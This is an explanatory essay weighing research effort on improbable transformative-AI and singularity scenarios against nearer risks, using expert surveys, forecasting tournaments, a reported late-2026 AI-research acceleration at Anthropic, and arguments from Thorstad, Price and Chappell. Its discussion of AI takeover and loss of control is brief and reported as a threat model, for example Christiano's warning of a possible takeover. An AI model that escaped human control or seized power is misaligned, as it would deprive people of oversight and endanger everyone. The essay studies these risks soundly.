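# Allocating research effort between improbable, transformative AI scenarios and more pressing risks

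## What is being weighed against what

Anyone who funds or does research on large-scale risks has to divide limited money and time between very different dangers. One is an extreme AI scenario, such as a machine that improves itself until nobody can control it. This may never happen, but it could affect everyone alive and everyone who might live later. Pandemics, nuclear war, and the harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and fraud, look nearer or better established. AI researchers, philanthropists and, more recently, government officials disagree about how to split the effort.

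The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes the British statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1982 that "the urgent drives out the important", and that people had therefore written little about ethical machines. Good had written in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, so neglecting the subject in 1982 probably did less harm than Good's forecast implied.

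A generation later, a group of leading AI researchers made nearly the opposite complaint. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on AI's long-term future, partly to sort out "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety about AI, according to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, summarised its findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The panel as a whole doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. One subgroup noted that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the many opportunities and problems of ordinary applications. It suggested telling people about the "low likelihood" of the radical outcomes and turning attention back to "actionable,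 shorter-term challenges". The panel's examples of such challenges included privacy and making machines that can explain their reasoning.

Even in 2009, the disagreement was mostly about how to divide research effort between the extreme scenarios and shorter-term risks. On the extreme scenarios, the panelists agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted work on what exactly an intelligence explosion would be and how likely it was. Their shorter-term recommendations extended to harms that had not yet been seen, including malicious software that could learn about its victims, although the chairs knew of nobody who had yet used advances in AI for such purposes.

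### The scenarios and the risks

The broadest term for the AI scenarios is "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) gave this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. An example would be software that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments so well that technological progress speeds up as much as it did in the industrial revolution. Such software would not have to match people at everything. Under Karnofsky's more concrete test, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human labour.

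A technological singularity is a narrower and stranger idea. It is a hypothesised period in which AI improves itself, or drives research, so fast that people can no longer foresee or control what happens. Vinge (1993) helped popularise the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and expected the event between 2005 and 2030. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* discusses an example of the speeds involved, a growth model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. If intelligence instead doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years.

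Doubts about a singularity do not necessarily apply to transformative AI. Thorstad considers the singularity improbable, partly because good ideas get harder to find as research goes on and because rapid growth usually levels off. But Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about AI's economic effects, saying they "merit serious consideration". A transformation that took thirty years could rival the industrial revolution without a singularity.

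Neither term implies a disaster. The usual terms for disasters are "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", both of which have been defined in U.S. law since 2022. Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. It defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction.

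Philosophers often use a wider definition. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom also applies the term to outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. He contrasts these with horrors that humanity could outlast, such as a decade-long Nazi-style Reich. A permanent worldwide Reich would plausibly be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but not under the statute. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

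The expected value of acting on a risk is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, with a 99% chance of saving none, has an expected value of 10 lives. Marginal value is the good that one more unit of effort does, given the effort already going in. *Thinking at the margin*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, gives an example in which 1,000 people working in some area have each produced 10 units of expected value, but the next person would add only 5. A newcomer deciding whether to join should count the 5 units they would add, rather than the average of 10.

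### Three probabilities

People who call an AI catastrophe improbable may have any of three probabilities in mind:

- the chance that the scenario occurs, for instance that somebody builds transformative AI by 2040;
- the chance that it ends in disaster, if it occurs;
- the chance that a given piece of work averts the disaster, if one is otherwise on its way.

The expected value of the work depends on the product of three probabilities and the size of the loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the scenario has a 50% chance of occurring, that it would have a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and that one researcher's career has a one-in-a-million chance of averting the disaster. The product of these probabilities is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.000001, or one in 20 million. If the scenario has only a 1% chance of occurring, the product falls to one in a billion. That fiftyfold difference is large,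 but reasonable people could easily differ by more than that over what one career can achieve.

The case for working on a risk depends on how likely the work is to change the outcome, as well as on how likely the bad outcome is. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this distinction to AI safety. In a Pascal's mugging, a swindler promises an enormous reward at a minuscule probability to persuade a believer in expected value to hand over a wallet. Critics sometimes say that AI safety work has the same structure, and defenders reply that it cannot, because the chance of doom is high. The post rejects both positions with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell doesn't make the offer any better,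 because the stranger has almost no chance of being able to fix the coin.

The post also claims that one person's chance of averting an AI disaster is high enough, since almost anyone is within about four steps of a president or the head of an AI company. This argument is thin because it shows that influence is possible but not how likely it is. One reader asked for an estimate. Another pointed out that the stranger in the story either helps or does nothing, whereas safety work can also make a disaster more likely, and people in the field disagree about which projects do. The relevant figure is therefore the chance of averting a disaster minus the chance of causing one.

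It is also not obvious whether to count an individual's chance of making a difference or the whole group's. The philosopher Petra Kosonen imagines an asteroid on course for Earth and a large stock of cheap defences, each with a very low probability of working. Launching many would almost certainly stop the asteroid. A summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* explains that someone who dismisses each defence because it probably won't make a difference will launch none. Kosonen takes this as a reason to look at what the whole group can achieve.

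The chance of disaster also depends on the scenario. Thorstad notes that the best-known argument for existential risk from AI relies heavily on an intelligence explosion to explain how a single system could outrun everyone else and take control. Transformative AI in general is more probable than a singularity, since it includes slower and milder developments, but it takes a separate argument to show that slower and less powerful AI could still cause an existential catastrophe. Multiplying a high probability from a forecast of transformative AI by the chance of disaster from a singularity would therefore be a mistake.

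### Three senses of "more pressing"

"Pressing", like "improbable", has several meanings. One risk can be more pressing than another because it will arrive sooner, because people are more certain of it, or because the next hour of work on it would do more good. People arguing about AI switch between these meanings, often under the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared other writers' definitions of the two labels and found that they combined four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how well people understand those effects, and how extreme they are. As a result, some problems don't fit neatly under either label. Biased algorithms, for example, already exist, but the injustice they do could have lasting and even irreversible effects on inequality.

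Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe a dispute in which the two sides addressed different questions. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the 2009 panel, answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey evidence that experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the risk is and whether work on it today would help.

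The senses do sometimes connect. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. In the version Karnofsky quotes, Ng explained that the danger was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. He was treating distance as evidence that another hour of research would be wasted. It may be good evidence, but someone could agree that the danger is distant and still think useful work is possible now, such as the research on verifying complex systems that the 2009 panel wanted.

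An extra hour of work on a more certain problem can do less good than an hour on a less certain one. In *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks problems by where an additional person can do the most good "given how effort is already allocated in society". It judges them by scale, neglectedness and solvability, a method with its own difficulties. 80,000 Hours says climate change will cause many millions of avoidable deaths, but ranks it well below AI and engineered pandemics, which get far less attention for their size. The ranking holds only for the current division of effort, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice.

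### Who is deciding

A researcher cannot work on every risk in one career. 80,000 Hours suggests imagining the ideal allocation of the world's resources, identifying the problems furthest below their ideal share, and choosing one that suits the researcher. It estimates that a person may have 100 times the impact in a job that fits better, so a gifted vaccine designer could be right to stay in that field even if AI were the more pressing problem in general.

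A foundation can fund many projects at once, and under a policy of "hits-based giving", a few large successes can make up for many failures. In line with this policy, Karnofsky described asking of any cause what its most extreme scenarios would be, "even if they're unlikely". Probability still affected how much priority AI received. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and wrote that without this belief AI would probably have remained one of the foundation's areas, but not such a high priority.

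A government is responsible for all the risks together. The American statute requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from across the government, including the Treasury and NASA. It also requires a report to Congress within a year of the law's passage and every ten years after that. A ten-year interval is more suitable for supervolcanoes, which the statute lists as a threat, than for AI.

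Governments can also change the total effort a problem receives, and the best total is a separate question from what one person should do next. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest*, a forum post by someone who has coached people for 80,000 Hours, shows how widely the answers can differ. Person A thinks the next workers on some risk will be extremely useful, but that nothing will be left for the 101st to do. Person B thinks each extra worker will achieve a tenth as much, but that the 101st will be almost as useful as the first. A has the stronger reason to work on the risk personally, but B should probably want humanity to invest about 10,000 times as much as A would want. One reader added the caveat that if hundreds of other people are about to start on an easy problem, they will probably solve it without A.

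### The label "low-probability"

The panel's scepticism and Ng's remark suggest that "low-probability" fairly described the common view among AI researchers in the 2010s, though that view was already shifting. About five years after the panel, Selman reported in *Intelligence Explosion* that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of researchers as machines began to see and hear. In 2026 the label is disputed. 80,000 Hours now plans around the possibility of human-level general AI within a decade, while Thorstad's argument against the singularity supports low confidence in one particular, very fast version of events.

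## How probable these scenarios are, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The best-known estimate comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the following century at one in ten. He reached this figure by multiplying two others, a 50% chance that somebody develops human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that an existential catastrophe follows if they do.

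Ord's equivalent figures were about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not count here if the survivors could rebuild. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The resulting range for AI (about 3% to 30%) overlaps with the range for engineered pandemics (about 1% to 10%), so we can't safely say which catastrophe is more likely. Even with that margin of error, the estimated risk from AI is at least ten times the risk from nuclear war.

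Splitting the estimate into the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and the chance of disaster if it does also shows how far new evidence could move the total. If arrival were certain, Ord's total would rise only from 10% to 20%, unless the same evidence also changed the chance of disaster. Lowering the chance of disaster after arrival from 20% to 1% would cut the total from 10% to 0.5%, but most of the recent evidence is about arrival.

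### What AI researchers expect

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the largest survey of AI researchers at the time in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

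For disaster, the survey used three wordings and gave each to a different random group. The survey's 2024 preprint has the full results:

| What the respondents put a probability on | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction, or disempowerment about as severe and permanent | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

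Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability in the last row should be no higher than in the first, but its median is twice as high. Each respondent saw only one wording, so none were inconsistent, but the wording seems to have doubled the typical answer.

The wording of the question had a large effect on the dates respondents gave. When Grace and colleagues asked in what year there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do every task, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they gave respondents the years and asked for probabilities, the combined answer reached 50% at 34 years. Respondents asked about all occupations gave a 50% date of 2116, nearly 70 years later than the date for all tasks, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

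The mean estimate of the risk is about three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. The median describes a typical researcher's view, but a funder who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, and who wants to calculate an expected loss, should use the mean.

People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, though Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only about a tenth of the respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the self-selected audience for a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the first question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, much higher than that of the survey respondents.

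### The forecasting tournament

Expertise in building AI does not make someone an expert forecaster, so *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%, about eight times as much. Both figures are for extinction alone, so they should be somewhat lower than estimates that also cover permanent disempowerment.

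The participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Each side had probably heard the other's case, so a lack of exposure to it is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has scored some of the short-range questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so than domain experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%; an AI system did so in July 2025. Across four AI measures, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

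The results on the AI questions give some reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI will arrive. They are little evidence about what AI will do after that, including whether the experts are right about extinction. The experts also made errors in other fields. They were too optimistic about green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters were closer, at $4.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimate of any long-run risk.

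### The forecasts of November 2026

In early November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published an inside look at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

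Within a week, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, had sharply changed its forecast dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

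The group used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending recent trends in a straight line or a simple curve gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The group also took its existing model of AI progress and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding, which gave a median of February 2027. Few futures matched, and even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. The group takes this as a sign that progress is faster than it thought, but the failed prediction is also a reason for some caution about the model.

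The group's recent record is uneven. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure the group later revised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had barely changed. By November the group judged the acceleration due to AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. It is sensible to change a forecast when good evidence arrives, but after such a large change in three months, this one could change again.

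The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Many others remained sceptical. The researcher Ege Erdil, for example, has argued that full automation is likely to take decades. An earlier survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel fell between these views. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and doing years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance that AI would still be only a useful assistant. One reader objected that this summary misreports the panel's answers. If the 23% figure is even roughly right, "low-probability" is a poor description of the rapid scenario.

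None of these figures is a probability of disaster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, even though it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Fast arrival may still make disaster more likely, because it leaves less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the goals its makers intend. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If they are right, a forecaster who comes to expect an earlier arrival should also raise the chance of catastrophe after it, and Ord's two factors would not be independent of timing. How much to raise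 it is a matter of judgement, since nobody has data on how such a transition goes.

### Whether the acceleration can last

A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not necessarily lead to a singularity. The version of the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad disputes requires AI's general intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that this will happen, and the evidence from Anthropic is more relevant to some of them than to others.

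Growth like this would be extraordinary, so Thorstad gives it a low initial probability and asks for very strong evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers had offered the example of Alan Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single point in history, from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. METR's finding also covers a short period, but it is much better evidence than the Turing example because it comes after decades of research and concerns machines that are helping to build their successors.

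Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on that research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts this and works out what it implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the report. Anthropic's progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each had contributed half, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total with no change in the growth of computing. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing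 power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discovery two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that about ten times the labour is needed, though this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

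If this is right, research can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, but doubling the pace takes about ten times the labour. For the acceleration to continue, each improvement in AI must add more research labour than the next improvement requires. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect the acceleration to continue for some time, because they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Thorstad would answer that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. Less than a year of strong acceleration is too short a period to show which view is right.

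Bottlenecks are the third reason. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against an immediate limit. But a doubled pace is equally compatible with a tenfold limit and with no limit, so it is little evidence for or against a singularity. Even a tenfold limit would hardly be reassuring, because if technology in general moved ten times as fast, the world would see a century of progress in a decade, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should prepare for.

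Physical limits are the fourth obstacle. Thorstad notes that chip factories now cost billions of dollars and that the best transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the recent acceleration, so Anthropic seems to be getting round this limit for now through better software. This cannot continue indefinitely if researchers need computing power to test their ideas, as they do in Cotra's model.

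The last reason is that performance tends to rise much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. METR's main published measure, an index of benchmark results, has been rising about twice as fast as before, but this would amount to an explosion only if the rate kept increasing.

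Thorstad's case against a full singularity therefore still holds, although his argument that good ideas get harder to find is weaker over the next year or two than it seemed. Someone who accepts all five of his reasons could still expect AI to replace human researchers this decade.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, none of which works for existential risk from AI. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do to estimate the chance of a car crash, but there is no comparable record of civilisations that built advanced AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of motion to predict an asteroid's path, but nobody has a theory of that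 kind for AI. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it gives a false impression of precision.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimates of very improbable events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred events that each have a true chance of one in 10,000. Most likely none of them will happen, and the forecaster will score almost as well as someone who got the probabilities right, despite overestimating every risk a hundredfold. The tournament's results support this point, since accuracy on the resolved questions was not associated with any particular view of the long-run risks. An experiment that Grace and colleagues cite also supports it. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was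 put, and were far lower when the graduates first saw example odds of other rare events.

Defenders of the estimates reply that a government that does nothing is also relying on a probability, but an unstated one. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 1% of its current level, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower.

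The same calculation shows when the unreliability of these estimates affects the decision. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the specialists' 3% and Ord's 10% are all above the 0.1% threshold, so the government could fund the measure without deciding which is right. If the measure cut the risk by only one ten-thousandth, the threshold would rise to 10%, and the decision would depend on which forecast the government trusted. The reply also proves less than it seems to, because a government may refuse to fund the measure if it doubts that the measure would work, whatever it thinks of the risk. Estimates of how well safety measures work are at least as unreliable as estimates of the risk itself.

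Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. Their main worry is about restrictions, which they argue a state must justify on grounds that the people affected could reasonably accept. They do not think a contested guess about extinction meets that standard. This is a strong argument against banning a technology on the basis of a survey median, but a much weaker one against funding research, which restricts nobody and may be the only way to get better estimates.

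## Why an improbable catastrophe can deserve effort, and whether very small probabilities should count

It can make sense to work on preventing a catastrophe that will probably never happen. The usual argument compares the loss that the work would avert, on average, with what the work would cost:

1. If nobody does anything more about it, a catastrophe has a probability *p* of happening, and it would cause a loss *L*.
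2. Some piece of work would remove a share *q* of that probability.
3. The work would therefore avert an expected loss of *p* × *q* × *L*.
4. The work has a cost *C*, which includes the good that the same people and money would have done elsewhere.
5. Work is worth doing if the expected loss it averts is greater than its cost.
6. This work is therefore worth doing if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*q* × *L*).

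Here *p* is the chance that the scenario occurs multiplied by the chance that it then ends in disaster. The last line gives a threshold for *p* that is inversely proportional to the size of the loss. Suppose a researcher could either save 100 lives over a career in ordinary medicine or remove one ten-thousandth of the risk of some catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 8 million people, its probability must be above 1 in 8 for reducing the risk to do more good. If it would kill all 8 billion people alive, a probability above 1 in 8,000 is enough. If it would kill 800,000, the researcher should choose medicine even if the catastrophe is certain, because work on the catastrophe would save only 80 lives on average.

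Premises 2 and 5 are the most doubtful. Premise 2 assumes that we can estimate how much the work would help, which is at least as hard as estimating the risk. Premise 5 applies the rule of expected value to every probability, and many philosophers think the rule fails for extremely small ones.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more damage a risk could do, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial in favor of less talk of an AI doomsday.

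Price compares how bad two kinds of error would be, borrowing an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Some invented numbers illustrate the reasoning. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy person, a doctor minimizing expected harm should treat anyone with more than a 1% chance of having a heart attack. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is more than about 91% sure. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room, because wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be so bad that the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it, even if they are experts.

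Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the elastic seals in its booster rockets. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours that launching would be too dangerous, but NASA officials objected and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management told the commission investigating the accident that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in the loss of the crew, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

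The *Challenger* disaster is a good reason to listen to the people who know a system best, but a weaker example of why the threshold for acting on a risk should be low. A 1 in 100 chance of killing seven people is already high by ordinary standards, and the engineers thought this launch was especially dangerous. The managers' main mistake was to underestimate the risk. If they had believed their engineers, they could have required very strong evidence of danger before delaying any launch and still have delayed this one.

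Price uses commercial aviation as a standard of acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 38,000 times as high.

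The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a flight. If the whole development of advanced AI is a single flight, the typical estimates of AI researchers and superforecasters are far above the limit. If each new AI model is a flight, and developers release 100 models a year for a century, a risk of 1 in 10 million per model adds up to about 1 in 1,000. That is below the superforecasters' estimate, but only by a factor of about four. Aviation also became this safe partly by learning from crashes, and Price acknowledges that people facing a novel risk can't rely on trial and error.

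### Why a low bar does not settle priorities

Price's principle covers when people can safely ignore a risk, but not which risk to work on first. Many risks could meet its low threshold for attention, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and some exotic physics experiments.

The bar is also low only if the alternative would do a modest amount of good. The researcher in the earlier example could save 100 lives in medicine, so the bar for a catastrophe that would kill everyone was 1 in 8,000. If the same researcher could instead save 100,000 lives in expectation through pandemic research, the bar would rise to 1 in 8, even though the catastrophe would be just as bad and just as probable as before.

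Price accepts that time and money are finite and recommends studying short-term and long-term AI risks together, because decisions made now may limit what people can do later. This makes sense where one piece of work helps with both, but it doesn't help a foundation choose between AI research and vaccines.

Some people who worry about AI think that if there were only a 1% chance of early general AI systems making large gains in capability, those scenarios would deserve little attention, because many urgent dangers are more probable. They give AI priority because they think the chance is far higher. One reply is that small risks add up, since ten independent 1% chances of extinction make a combined chance of nearly 10%. That is a strong reason for the world to spend more on extinction risks in general, but it doesn't show that any one of the ten should come before a danger that is equally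 bad and ten times as likely.

Still, a 1% chance is too high to dismiss without looking at the alternatives. A more probable danger may be far less harmful, or may already have so many people working on it that another would add little.

### Chappell's minimal argument

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, a more modest claim than a ranking of risks. He starts from the claim that humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, since nothing in principle prevents it. Because the timing is so uncertain, he thinks a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years. He also argues that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive the event, and that even slow progress could gradually leave people without power. To reach his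 conclusion, he adds the principle that people should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.

The 1% here is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance of disaster. If Ord's 20% is the right chance of an existential catastrophe once it arrives, the combined probability is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. That is well above the bar of 1 in 8,000 for the researcher who could otherwise save 100 lives, but well below the bar of 1 in 8 for the one who could do excellent pandemic research. Chappell leaves open what form the precautions should take, and says the argument is for people who deny that AI safety is worth discussing at all.

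One reader of the essay objected that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade, so the starting estimate should be far below 1%. Chappell replied that it is much more likely in a decade with surprising progress and worried experts than in a decade picked at random. The forecasts and the measured acceleration of late 2026 make this reply much stronger, and 1% now looks cautious. The same reader also argued that plenty of people already work on AI risk and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. A higher probability of arrival doesn't answer these objections, because they concern how much good further work would do. Chappell did not say whether current safety research is useful.

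Chappell's earlier essay, *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), gives a more general reason to distrust very low estimates. It draws on a point from Ord and colleagues, that the chance of a flaw in an argument can be much larger than the tiny probability the argument produces. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

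The danger of this reasoning is that people can use it to justify counting almost any large number. The blog Reflective Altruism, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that defenders of work on existential risk often assign "nontrivial" probabilities to enormous values without substantial new arguments for them. In one of its examples, a writer gives a 0.01% chance to an estimate that 10<sup>52</sup> happy people could live in the future. That leaves an expected 10<sup>48</sup> people, so lowering the risk of extinction by only one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would be worth 10<sup>28</sup> lives. The objection is strong here because the conclusion depends on a 0.01% probability that has little support. It is much weaker against a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, since there are surveys, forecasts and some direct measurements to draw on.

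### Pascal's mugging

If the loss can be as large as 10<sup>48</sup> lives, the probability *p* needed to justify effort becomes so low that almost any story meets it. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the consequences in a short dialogue. Bostrom credits the name to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep a more modest promise, but he turns down even an offer of 2,000 times the money. He reasons that the chance of repayment falls as the promised sum rises, so a bigger promise isn't necessarily a better deal.

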